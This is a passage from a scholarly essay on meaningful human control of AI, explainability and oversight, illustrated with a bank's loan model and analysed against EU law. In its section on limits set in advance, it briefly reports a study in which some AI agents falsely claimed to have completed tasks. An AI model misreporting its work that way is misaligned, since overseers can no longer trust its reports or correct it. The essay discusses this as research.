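- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the applicant, the model and its likely errors to recognise a refusal that should not stand.
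- *Self-control*: she can act on her own judgement, and is not too exhausted or intimidated to do so.
- *Fitting intentions*: she means to catch bad decisions, and is not simply trying to clear the queue.

A bank can meet some of these conditions and undermine the rest. If it gives an officer full authority and good information but pays her by the number of cases she closes, it works against fitting intentions. If it disciplines officers whose approved applicants later default, she may see that a refusal is wrong but not dare to reverse it. An officer could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to make the system track fairness between groups, because the conditions concern her own situation, tracking and tracing concern the whole system, and she sees only one application at a time.

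*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by treating oversight as the work of an organisation. Its framework separates the *task layer*, where people and the AI do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where other people monitor that work and intervene. It divides oversight into at least three kinds. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In *systemic* oversight, someone watches for trends across many cases and can retrain the AI or reorganise the work. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces the law and the organisation's contracts.

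In their hospital example, an AI marks possible bleeding on brain scans, and a radiologist or emergency doctor uses the marks to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer monitors the AI's performance for changes over time. At the bank, comparing approval rates between groups every month would be systemic oversight.

The framework also judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, they also detect its errors. At the highest, they correct the errors and leave good outputs alone, so that people and AI together may do better than either alone.

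Measuring results is a better test than checking that someone holds the title of overseer, but it is hard to apply. To know how much harm an overseer prevented, the bank would have to estimate what would have happened without her. Baum and Laux also point out that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough". The framework is a proposal from a 2025 research seminar and has not been tested. Baum co-wrote both this framework and the article by Sterz and colleagues, so the agreement among these proposals is not independent support for them.

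### What the control is for

How much human control is enough depends on its purpose. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) argues that people who call for human control often fail to say what they want it to achieve. The paper distinguishes five purposes, and each would require something different of the bank.

| Purpose | What might be enough at the bank |
| --- | --- |
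| Safety and accuracy | Whatever arrangement causes the fewest harmful errors |
| Responsibility and accountability | Someone who clearly has to answer for refusals and knows enough to do so |
| Morality and dignity | A person who makes the final decision on every application |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Applicants who understand the process well enough to accept or challenge it |
| Institutional stability | Customers who believe that people are in charge |

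These purposes can conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. If review by the bank's officers made decisions less accurate, safety would be a reason to have them decide only when to use the model, instead of reviewing individual cases. The loss of accuracy would be irrelevant to someone who thinks that a machine should never make the final decision about a person's life. That view is most common in debates about killing, but Davidovic notes that it also arises over medical care and social services.

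Davidovic is more permissive about responsibility than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. She thinks even an arbitrary choice of who has control might be enough to assign responsibility, provided the choice is clear, though she would also want that person to understand the system well enough to form a justified belief about its output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object to holding people responsible for what they could not control, because it is unfair and may not stand up in court. The difference matters less if the bank only needs to know who will pay compensation, since someone can owe compensation without being at fault. But it would be unjust to blame an officer for a decision she had no real chance to change.

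Institutional stability is the most awkward of these purposes because it may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic's example is a backup driver who does not make a self-driving car safer but reassures pedestrians. She does not say whether that reassurance is a good reason to have the driver. At the bank, institutional stability would conflict with the other purposes if customers trusted an officer's signature and so stopped challenging refusals the officer had not read.

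Each word in the phrase is also ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or the person, who might need particular qualifications. It may also describe what people should keep control over, such as deciding what makes someone a good borrower. When a model learns this from old loans, people lose some of that control, and an officer does not regain it by reviewing refusals one at a time. "Human" could refer to the officer, the developer, the applicant or the government, and "control" could extend to the training data or to whether banks may use such models at all. Liu and Xu report that there is still no universally accepted definition. A claim that a system is under meaningful human control is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies who controls what, and for what purpose.

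### Limits set in advance

Most of these accounts assume that a person can look at a decision and change it. This is difficult with AI agents, which may take too many actions during a task for anyone to review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 an hour and she spent a minute checking each, reviewing an eight-hour day's work would take her more than five hours, and there would be little point in having the agent.

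Reviewing only the overall pattern would take less time, but the review may come too late. In the example, the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, because the slot is taken or the request came at short notice. Students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the meetings it has declined are with students. The research leader would never have agreed to neglect them.

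Baum and colleagues explain this using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between *proximal* and *distal* reasons. Proximal reasons bear on the immediate action, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond well to every reason to brake or change lanes and still drive in a way its owner would not want. Similarly, the agent tracks the reasons for each refusal but not the research leader's commitment to her students.

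Baum and colleagues propose that the user write down these broader reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue;
- the limits on what it may do;
- the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person.

The user lets the agent work, inspects what it did, and revises the agenda. The research leader might add that students' requests take priority, and that the agent must ask her before declining a second request from the same student. By setting conditions under which the agent must stop, she restores immediate oversight where she thinks she will need it, so limits set in advance supplement human intervention rather than replace it.

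Meaningful human control requires more than a written agenda. The software must be able to represent the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another, keep records that a person can realistically read, and apply revisions promptly. The agent must also follow the agenda. *Tracking*, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, then means that the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does.

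The user cannot foresee or control every message, so Baum and colleagues ask instead whether she took proper precautions by writing, checking and revising an adequate agenda. They argue that she owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. The company that supplied the agent may also have to answer for the harm, for instance if the agent ignored her instructions.

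The military debate had already moved in this direction. *Meaningful human command* (2023) examines whether meaningful control is possible over weapons that act very fast. It explores directives that commanders would write before deployment, an approach it treats as a matter of command more than control.

Limits set in advance work only if people think of them. The research leader can tell the agent to ask her about anything unusual, but then the agent or other software has to recognise what is unusual. Inspection is meant to reveal what she missed, but by then the agent may already have turned students away or sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. A later revision is a poor substitute for stopping an action that causes irreversible harm.

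Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that the agenda could create an illusion of control. A company could produce well-written agendas and regular inspection reports without changing what its agents do. Inspection is also unreliable if the agent's reports are false. In a live test by Shapira and colleagues, which Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported that they had completed tasks when the system's state showed they had not. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until software can meet the demands of advance oversight for it.

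## Whether explanations can give people control

The accounts of human control disagree about who should have it, but they all ask for more than information. That suggests a short argument:

1. Someone controls a decision only if they know enough to judge it, have the power to change it, and have the time, competence and authority to use that power.
2. An explanation supplies at most part of the knowledge.
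3. An explanation is therefore not enough for control.

Power and authority are different here. A loan officer has the power to reverse a refusal if the software lets her, and the authority if the bank allows it and will back her up afterwards.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) interprets the many corporate and policy principles that require AI to be explainable as assuming that an explanation gives people control by letting them "accept, disregard, challenge, or overrule" a decision. An explanation can do this only for people who already have the power, time and authority to do so.

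### Testing the premises

The first premise should specify what kind of knowledge control requires. Anyone can unplug a machine without knowing what is wrong with it, but that only gives them control over whether it runs, not over whether its decisions are good. To stop only the bad decisions, a person has to be able to tell them from the good ones, which takes knowledge of the cases but not necessarily of the model.

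The premise is also too strict if it means that one person must have everything on the list. For example, an officer may know that a refusal is wrong, but only her manager can reverse it. Together they control the decision, as long as her message reaches him in time and he acts on it.

The second premise is too strong. An explanation can save time, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments, and it may build competence in people who also learn how the cases turned out. It might also make an officer bolder by giving her a stated reason to cite if her manager asks why she reversed a refusal. But no explanation can give her the power to reverse refusals or the right to use that power. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, because someone who lacks either the power or the right has no control.

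### Five loan officers

The newly trained nurse discussed earlier has a predicted risk of 50%. The bank's policy is to disregard her short job history, which would lower the prediction to 35%, below the 40% limit, so she should get the loan. The table varies the officer's position, but the officer always means well and is not afraid of her manager. It applies three accounts of control: the power to overrule that Robbins describes; the conditions for an effective overseer (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions); and tracking and tracing.

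| The officer | Can she overrule the refusal? | Is she an effective overseer? | Does the system meet the tracking and tracing conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees explanations but can't reverse refusals | No | No, she lacks causal power | Only if someone acts on her reports |
| Can reverse refusals but sees no explanations | Yes | Yes, if the file mentions the nursing course | Yes, for facts in the file |
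| Has both, but 300 files a day | On paper | Only for the files she has time to check | Only for those files |
| Has both and plenty of time, but no evidence beyond the model's inputs | Yes | No, she lacks epistemic access | No, she can't tell the nurse from anyone else with the same figures |
| Never sees single cases, but sets the limit, checks error rates and runs appeals | Only on appeal | Of the system, but not of each refusal before it takes effect | Yes, if she understands the model and accepts that she answers for it |

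The officer who can't reverse refusals shows that an explanation alone doesn't guarantee control. She can read that job history added 10 points to the nurse's risk and know that this conflicts with the bank's policy, but she still has to send the refusal letter.

An officer who sees no explanations may be much better placed, because this one decision depends on her own evidence about the applicant. If she finds the nursing certificate in the file, she can approve the loan without knowing why the model refused it, but if the file is empty, she can only guess.

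An officer who receives 300 proposed refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours has about 90 seconds for each. Suppose that 20 of the 300 are wrong and that she needs 10 minutes to check a file properly. She can check 45, and if she picks them at random she will catch three of the wrong ones on average. Explanations could help her choose which files to check, but spending 30 seconds on the explanation for every file would leave time for only 30 proper checks. She would come out ahead if those 30 files included more than three wrong refusals, which is over one and a half times what chance would give. If the explanations pointed her to 10 of the 20, she would catch more than three times as many as with random checks, but the other 10 applicants would still receive a refusal that nobody had properly checked.

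More time doesn't help an officer who has only the model's inputs, because an explanation computed from debt and job history adds no information about the applicant beyond those two facts. Suppose 100 applicants have the same figures as the nurse. Twenty have just finished training, and two of those would default, while 48 of the other 80 would. The model is therefore right to predict a 50% default rate for the group. An officer who could telephone the applicants would approve the 20 new graduates and expect two defaults. An officer who can't call them has complete power over each decision but lacks the information to use it well. If she also approved 20 people, she would have to pick them blindly and expect 10 defaults.

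The manager who never sees a single case has the strongest claim to control of the whole system. She could raise the limit, but that would also admit other applicants with a 50% risk, so it would be better to change the model or add a rule about training courses. Appeals bring her facts the model never received. But she has less control than her position suggests. Her error rates cover only the people the bank approved, unless it also lends to a small random sample of those it would have refused. An appeal helps the nurse only if she knows she can make one and wins it before she loses the house. The manager's role isn't enough for someone who thinks a person must make every final decision about another person's life.

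### Whether control requires an explanation

Explanations could still be necessary for control even if they are not sufficient. *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022), a short notice from the French engineering school Télécom Paris, argues for this as follows: explanations let people justify what they do in morally important situations, being able to justify an action helps make people responsible for it, and responsibility brings meaningful human control.

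The reasoning is persuasive for an officer who approves or refuses loans based only on the model's output. If she can't explain why the model gave 50%, she can offer the nurse only the number. But the reasoning treats an explanation of the model's output as if it were an explanation of the decision. The officer who has the certificate in front of her can fully justify lending to the nurse, and take responsibility for that decision, without explaining the model. An explanation of the model is necessary only when the model's output is the whole reason for the decision.

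Robbins thinks that requiring explainable AI is a mistake even there. He starts from the point that some decisions call for an explanation, whoever makes them, and others don't. He would not expect his daughter to explain why she suddenly started dancing, but he would if she hit her brother. Refusing a loan calls for an explanation, and he argues that a bank should therefore not leave it to a machine-learning model. Making the model explainable would not help, because of what he calls a catch-22:

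1. An explanation gives someone control only if they can check whether the model's reasons were acceptable.
2. They can check this only if they already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. If they already know this, they can write those reasons into an ordinary program.
4. They then have no need for machine learning.

The third step is the weak one. A bank may know that debt is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan and that height is not, without knowing how much risk a given debt adds for someone with a given job history. A model can learn that from past loans, and a loan officer can still check that height played no part. People can also recognise bad reasons they would not have thought to list. Someone writing a program to recognise wolves would not think to rule out snow in advance, but could see that it was a bad reason if a model relied on it.

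Robbins could reply that a list of acceptable reasons isn't enough, because an officer also has to judge whether an applicant's debt is high enough to justify a refusal. He does say that only someone with expertise in lending could tell whether a particular ratio of debt to income should count. But an officer who can judge a case when it arrives may not be able to write a rule for every case beforehand. The catch-22 is a more convincing reason to prefer interpretable models, which can learn their weights from data and still let people see them, than to give up on machine learning.

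Robbins accepts that explanations have another use. If a diagnostic model turned out to rely on patients' eye colour, doctors could not immediately say whether that was a good reason, but they could test the link. If it held up, they could use it themselves. The explanation would then add to medical knowledge without helping anyone decide whether to overrule the model today.

### Whether a good record is enough

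Some philosophers think that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation, even for serious decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews their arguments and replies to them. London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. They require more than a high test score, and would reject a program that predicted criminality from faces because experts know that faces are not evidence of criminality. Krishnan adds that people can find discrimination without explanations, by comparing outcomes between groups.

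Robbins objects that a good record doesn't justify a particular decision. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept that it belonged there because she is the best. A defender of reliability can answer that her record was a good reason to expect the operation to go well until someone saw the sponge. That seems right, but it concedes that a record isn't enough for control. People can use a record to decide how much to rely on a system when they know nothing else about the case. To control the system, they also need a way to notice exceptions. The surgeon's reasons are one way, and a nurse who counts the sponges is another.

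Robbins himself thinks accuracy is enough for some tasks. He cites a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. He argues that it can't do harm, since at worst it misses a case that the operator would have had to catch anyway. But he notes a colleague's worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. If they did, even an accurate program could make some outcomes worse.

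Buijsman bases his first reply on this kind of interaction. When a person makes the final decision, its accuracy depends on how they use the AI as well as on how accurate the AI is. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those who had an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. This shows that a more accurate AI doesn't always lead to better decisions. It is weaker as an argument for explanations, because the usual kinds have done little to fix the problem in experiments. Buijsman thinks this is because they haven't made people understand the systems. That may be true, but then his claim is a prediction that better explanations would help. A bank could also conclude from the recruiter experiment that it should let the AI decide without a person.

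His other reply doesn't depend on outcomes. *Procedural justice* is the fairness of the way people reach a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the result. A defendant has a right to speak at her trial even if the court would have reached the correct verdict without hearing her. Buijsman brings together several versions of this idea:

- Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, both to plan how to meet the rules and to challenge mistakes.
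- Vaassen argues that people need them to shape their own lives.
- Lazar argues that those who hold power over others owe them reasons, because otherwise the power isn't legitimate.

These arguments change who is supposed to gain control. Robbins says that the explanation should go to the person using the system, because an applicant who learns that her debt was too high can't tell whether it really was too high for a loan. But the nurse can use an explanation without judging the bank's lending rules. If the bank tells her that her short job history counted against her, she can reply that she has just qualified. The officer doesn't know this, and she learns from the explanation that it matters. That gives her some influence over the decision, but only if someone at the bank has to listen.

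Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, but don't always need to be able to explain the AI. One of his examples is a health insurer whose model scores each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and regularly checks a sample of them. An employee treats the rest as complicated cases, examines them without help from the AI, and pays many of them. Every refusal therefore comes from someone who can give reasons for it, and nobody has to supervise the model claim by claim.

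The bank could do the same by approving low-risk applications automatically and giving the rest to officers who don't see the model's score. This would be harder for the bank than for the insurer. If the model held back 520 of every 1,000 applications, checking each one properly for ten minutes would take about 87 hours. Officers would also know that every application they received had failed the automatic screening, which might make them more likely to refuse. And an automatic approval can harm a borrower who can't afford the loan, whereas paying an insurance claim rarely harms anyone. Still, the arrangement gives people control over refusals without any explanation of the model.

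### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues, several dozen researchers from universities and technology companies, want to replace post hoc explanations for users with *verification*, in which experts in a field systematically test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. People would then rely on certified systems as patients rely on acetaminophen (paracetamol). Doctors have used the drug safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

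Their main argument against explanations is that one faithful to a complex model is too complicated for its users, while one that users can follow leaves out or distorts what the model did. They add that explanations tend to be least accurate near the boundary between outputs, which is where people most need them. They also object that an explanation describes the model, not the world. If LIME highlights a loan applicant's age, that doesn't show that age affects whether people repay. Age may not even be statistically related to repayment, because a model can use one fact to correct for distortions in another.

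An explanation can be useful without being complete, so the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. In the maze experiments, the explanation was itself a way to verify, so people don't always have to choose between explanation and verification. The objection that explanations describe the model is correct. It matters a great deal to a doctor who wants to know the cause of a disease, but less to an officer who wants to know whether the model penalised a nurse for being newly qualified, because that question is about the model.

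The comparison with acetaminophen also doesn't carry over easily to lending. A drug trial follows both the people who took the drug and those who took the placebo, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A patient can stop taking a drug that disagrees with her, but the nurse can't opt out of a refusal. Certification also applies to the system as a whole rather than to individual decisions. If experts certify a model as 90% accurate, about 100 of its next 1,000 decisions will be wrong, and nobody can tell from the certificate which ones.

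Like an explanation, a certificate only provides information. If nobody at the bank is required to withdraw a model that fails its tests, verification gives people no more control than explanation does.

Afroogh and colleagues criticize only post hoc explanations meant to win or adjust users' trust. They don't object to interpretable models, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults. One could therefore reply that explanations are useful for changing or challenging a system, even if they do little to help someone decide whether to trust it.

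Contestation supports this reply most clearly. A person may accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning. Buijsman sees no good way for her to do that unless someone tells her what the reasoning was, and publishing the model's error rates wouldn't help her.

The evidence that explanations help developers redesign systems is more mixed. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and anyone could guess why without an explanation method. Explanations might help more with subtler errors, but Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to correct a neural network apart from retraining it on different data. Researchers can now isolate and directly alter some of the internal parts of a network that affect its behaviour, though not always with the results they intended.

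### Giving experts something to change

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) tested what happens when people who see explanations can also act on them. The participants were 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had treated patients with diabetes. They all saw the same screen of explanations for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. It showed SHAP values, simplified decision rules and a summary of problems in the training data.

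The participants then had 10 minutes to improve the model by changing its training data, and could retrain it as often as they liked. Half worked manually, choosing which facts about patients the model should use and setting upper and lower limits for each. The other half could only review corrections that the software proposed and choose which to apply.

| | Manual changes | Proposed corrections |
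| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 37 | 37 |
| Share who made the model more accurate | 84% | 67% |
| Average share of attempts that improved accuracy | 71% | 51% |
| Change in trust | Not significant | Not significant |

The gap between 84% and 67% is only about six people, but the groups' finished models also differed clearly in accuracy. Trust barely changed in either group, and people who had built better models did not trust them significantly more, which is another reason not to use trust to measure whether people are in control.

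Both groups had the explanations, so the difference must come from what they were able to change. This supports the claim that control also requires power, which explanations don't provide. The comparison doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone had them. To find out, researchers would need to compare people with and without the explanations at each level of control.

The participants were steering a model, not treating patients, so they resemble the manager who sets the bank's limit more than the officer with a file. Their power also carried risks. Some manual changes made the model worse, and one participant thought it too dangerous to alter medical data directly. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that people who edit training data without expert checks may introduce bias or make the model fit that data too closely. They recommend combining manual and automatic changes,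 having colleagues approve them, and making every change reversible. These safeguards limit each person's power to give the group better control.

### Oversight in name only

Organisations often claim human control on much weaker grounds. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims that companies make to look greener than they are. They think the word "loop" misleads people because it has two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. A screen of explanations keeps the loan officer informed, but she is part of a control loop only if her response changes the decision.

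Wilson and colleagues draw on Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argues that the policies can do harm by letting agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the results. Showing the overseer an explanation may make it easier for an agency to avoid responsibility, because it can then say that a person saw the reasons and agreed.

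The person may also be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. An explanation on the screen could make this worse for the officer with 300 files a day, because if the nurse complains, the bank can show that the officer had the reason in front of her.

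Wilson and colleagues would test a claim of oversight by asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they regard the claim as probable humanwashing. This goes slightly too far, because an unmeasured effect may still exist, but it is reasonable to expect the organisation making the claim to have measured it.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, an AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, describes how the system assigned people using 24 pieces of data, including age, gender, disability and answers to an interview. About 30% went into the third group, which was meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and which in practice received little help. The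 government intended each result as advice to a clerk, who could accept or refuse it.

According to early statistics, clerks overrode just under 1% of the computer's results. This low rate doesn't prove that oversight failed, because a system that was almost always correct would need few corrections. But if the computer put even 10% of people in the wrong group, the clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of its mistakes. The clerks' reasons for accepting results also suggest that they weren't simply satisfied with them. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the government's evaluation, 80% of local job centres said the system should change.

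The rate may understate the clerks' influence. They had to match people's answers to preset options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work, so they could have affected a result without overriding it. In many areas the computer's result was effectively final, but in others clerks treated it as one part of a wider assessment.

Poland's clerks could change a result, but many lacked the time or felt they lacked the authority. Better explanations would not have affected their workload. The explanations might have helped a nervous clerk justify a change to a supervisor, or helped the supervisor argue against it.

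The unemployed people had even less control. They had no right to learn how the system worked or to demand that a person reconsider the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system deprived them of a right of appeal. The Berlin research institute HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category afterwards.

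Information about the system as a whole eventually helped, once it reached people who could use it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, after a dispute with the ministry that went partly through the courts. After the foundation published them, unemployed people could understand their results better, and some learned how to get the result they wanted. The national audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, for instance because it scored women differently from men.

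The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against the system in 2018, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019. The court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. No explanation of an individual result would have revealed that problem.

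## Explanation and human oversight in the law

Poland's job seekers could not find out how the computer had sorted them or require a person to review the result. European Union law now gives many people both rights, but in separate provisions with different conditions. It also requires companies to keep some AI systems under human control, though these duties mostly concern staff and system design rather than the people affected by decisions.

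The two most important laws are the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR governs personal data, and its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like product safety law. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is usually both provider and deployer.

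| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | The person whose data it uses | Notice of automated decisions and information about their logic, without having to ask |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | The same person | Information about the logic, on request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller | The same person | A limit on fully automated decisions, and a way to have a person intervene |
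| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | The deployer | Information for interpreting the output and using the system properly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | The deployer's overseers | A system they can understand, override and stop |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Its overseers, and indirectly everyone affected | Overseers with competence, training and authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the AI's role and of the decision |

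Of these provisions, only Article 22 of the GDPR lets the person affected require someone to look at the decision again.

### Decisions made without a person

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

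That list doesn't include an explanation, which appears only in the preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the regulation but doesn't create rights by itself. Articles 13 to 15 do entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for a particular result. This left room for Wachter and colleagues to argue in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has since answered much of the question in two judgments about credit scores.

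### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which facts it had used or how much weight each carried, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

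The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low. If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had not made a decision, OQ might never have received an explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one, and lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

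The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that this result rests on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The judgment doesn't settle what would happen if a bank lent to, say, a third of applicants with low scores. But it means a bank employee can't take a score outside Article 22 just by signing every refusal that follows from it.

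No outside agency is involved when a bank scores its own applicants, but guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give a similar answer. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the person who reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

Under these rules, a refusal that an officer merely signs counts as automated, so the applicant can demand an explanation and a human review. Oddly, the GDPR guarantees her neither if the officer examined the file properly, because Article 22 then doesn't apply.

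### What the company has to explain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. According to the Austrian court, the information the agency sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

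That court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

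The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

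The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful as well as easy to understand. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that complex models can meet both requirements. Like Rudin, he objects that post hoc explanations are only approximations, and he concludes that they are not a reliable basis for overturning an unfair decision. He would therefore allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models. He would not automate the decision at all when the outcome depends on what a person chooses to do, such as repaying a loan.

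This argument is strong against approximations such as LIME but weaker against counterfactual explanations. A bank can run its model on an altered application and report the result exactly, even if nobody can interpret the model.

A true counterfactual can still be unhelpful. Suppose the bank correctly tells the newly trained nurse that her predicted risk would have been 22% with debt in the lowest band. She still wouldn't know that her short job history also counted against her, which is the point she needs to challenge. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people respond to the decision and contest it. The nurse would therefore have a good argument that the bank must mention her job history too.

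In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) points out that what counts as a good explanation depends on why someone wants it. An applicant who plans to try again needs to know what she can change. If she suspects unfair treatment, she needs to know how the bank applied its criteria to other people, and an explanation of her own result may not tell her. Taylor also distinguishes between showing that explanations are valuable and showing that people have a right to them, because a right places a burden on others that has to be justified. Taylor thinks opaque systems often can't give the kind of reasons people want, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. This recommendation is persuasive for detecting discrimination, where comparing approval rates works better than reading refusal letters, but it wouldn't help the nurse show that the bank had misunderstood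 her case.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide in advance, for every case, whether secrecy outweighs access. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, so a judge might see the list of other customers' scores while CK does not.

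This is a reasonable compromise, since few customers could check a scoring formula themselves and a court can appoint an expert. But it can be very slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had failed to give CK adequate information. In February 2025, the courts were still deciding what the agency had to disclose.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the measures for human oversight and the system's performance, including differences between groups of people where relevant. When a bank deploys the system, the bank receives this information but its applicants do not.

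Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
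- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

An explanation could help an overseer understand the system and interpret its output. To override the output or stop the system, the overseer needs controls that the provider has to build.

Article 14's requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The article also doesn't mention the opposite error, which was the main problem among the dermatologists who rejected most of the good advice they received.

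Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for each file or forbid a bank to pay its officers by the number of files they close. "Support" could include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to interpret it that way.

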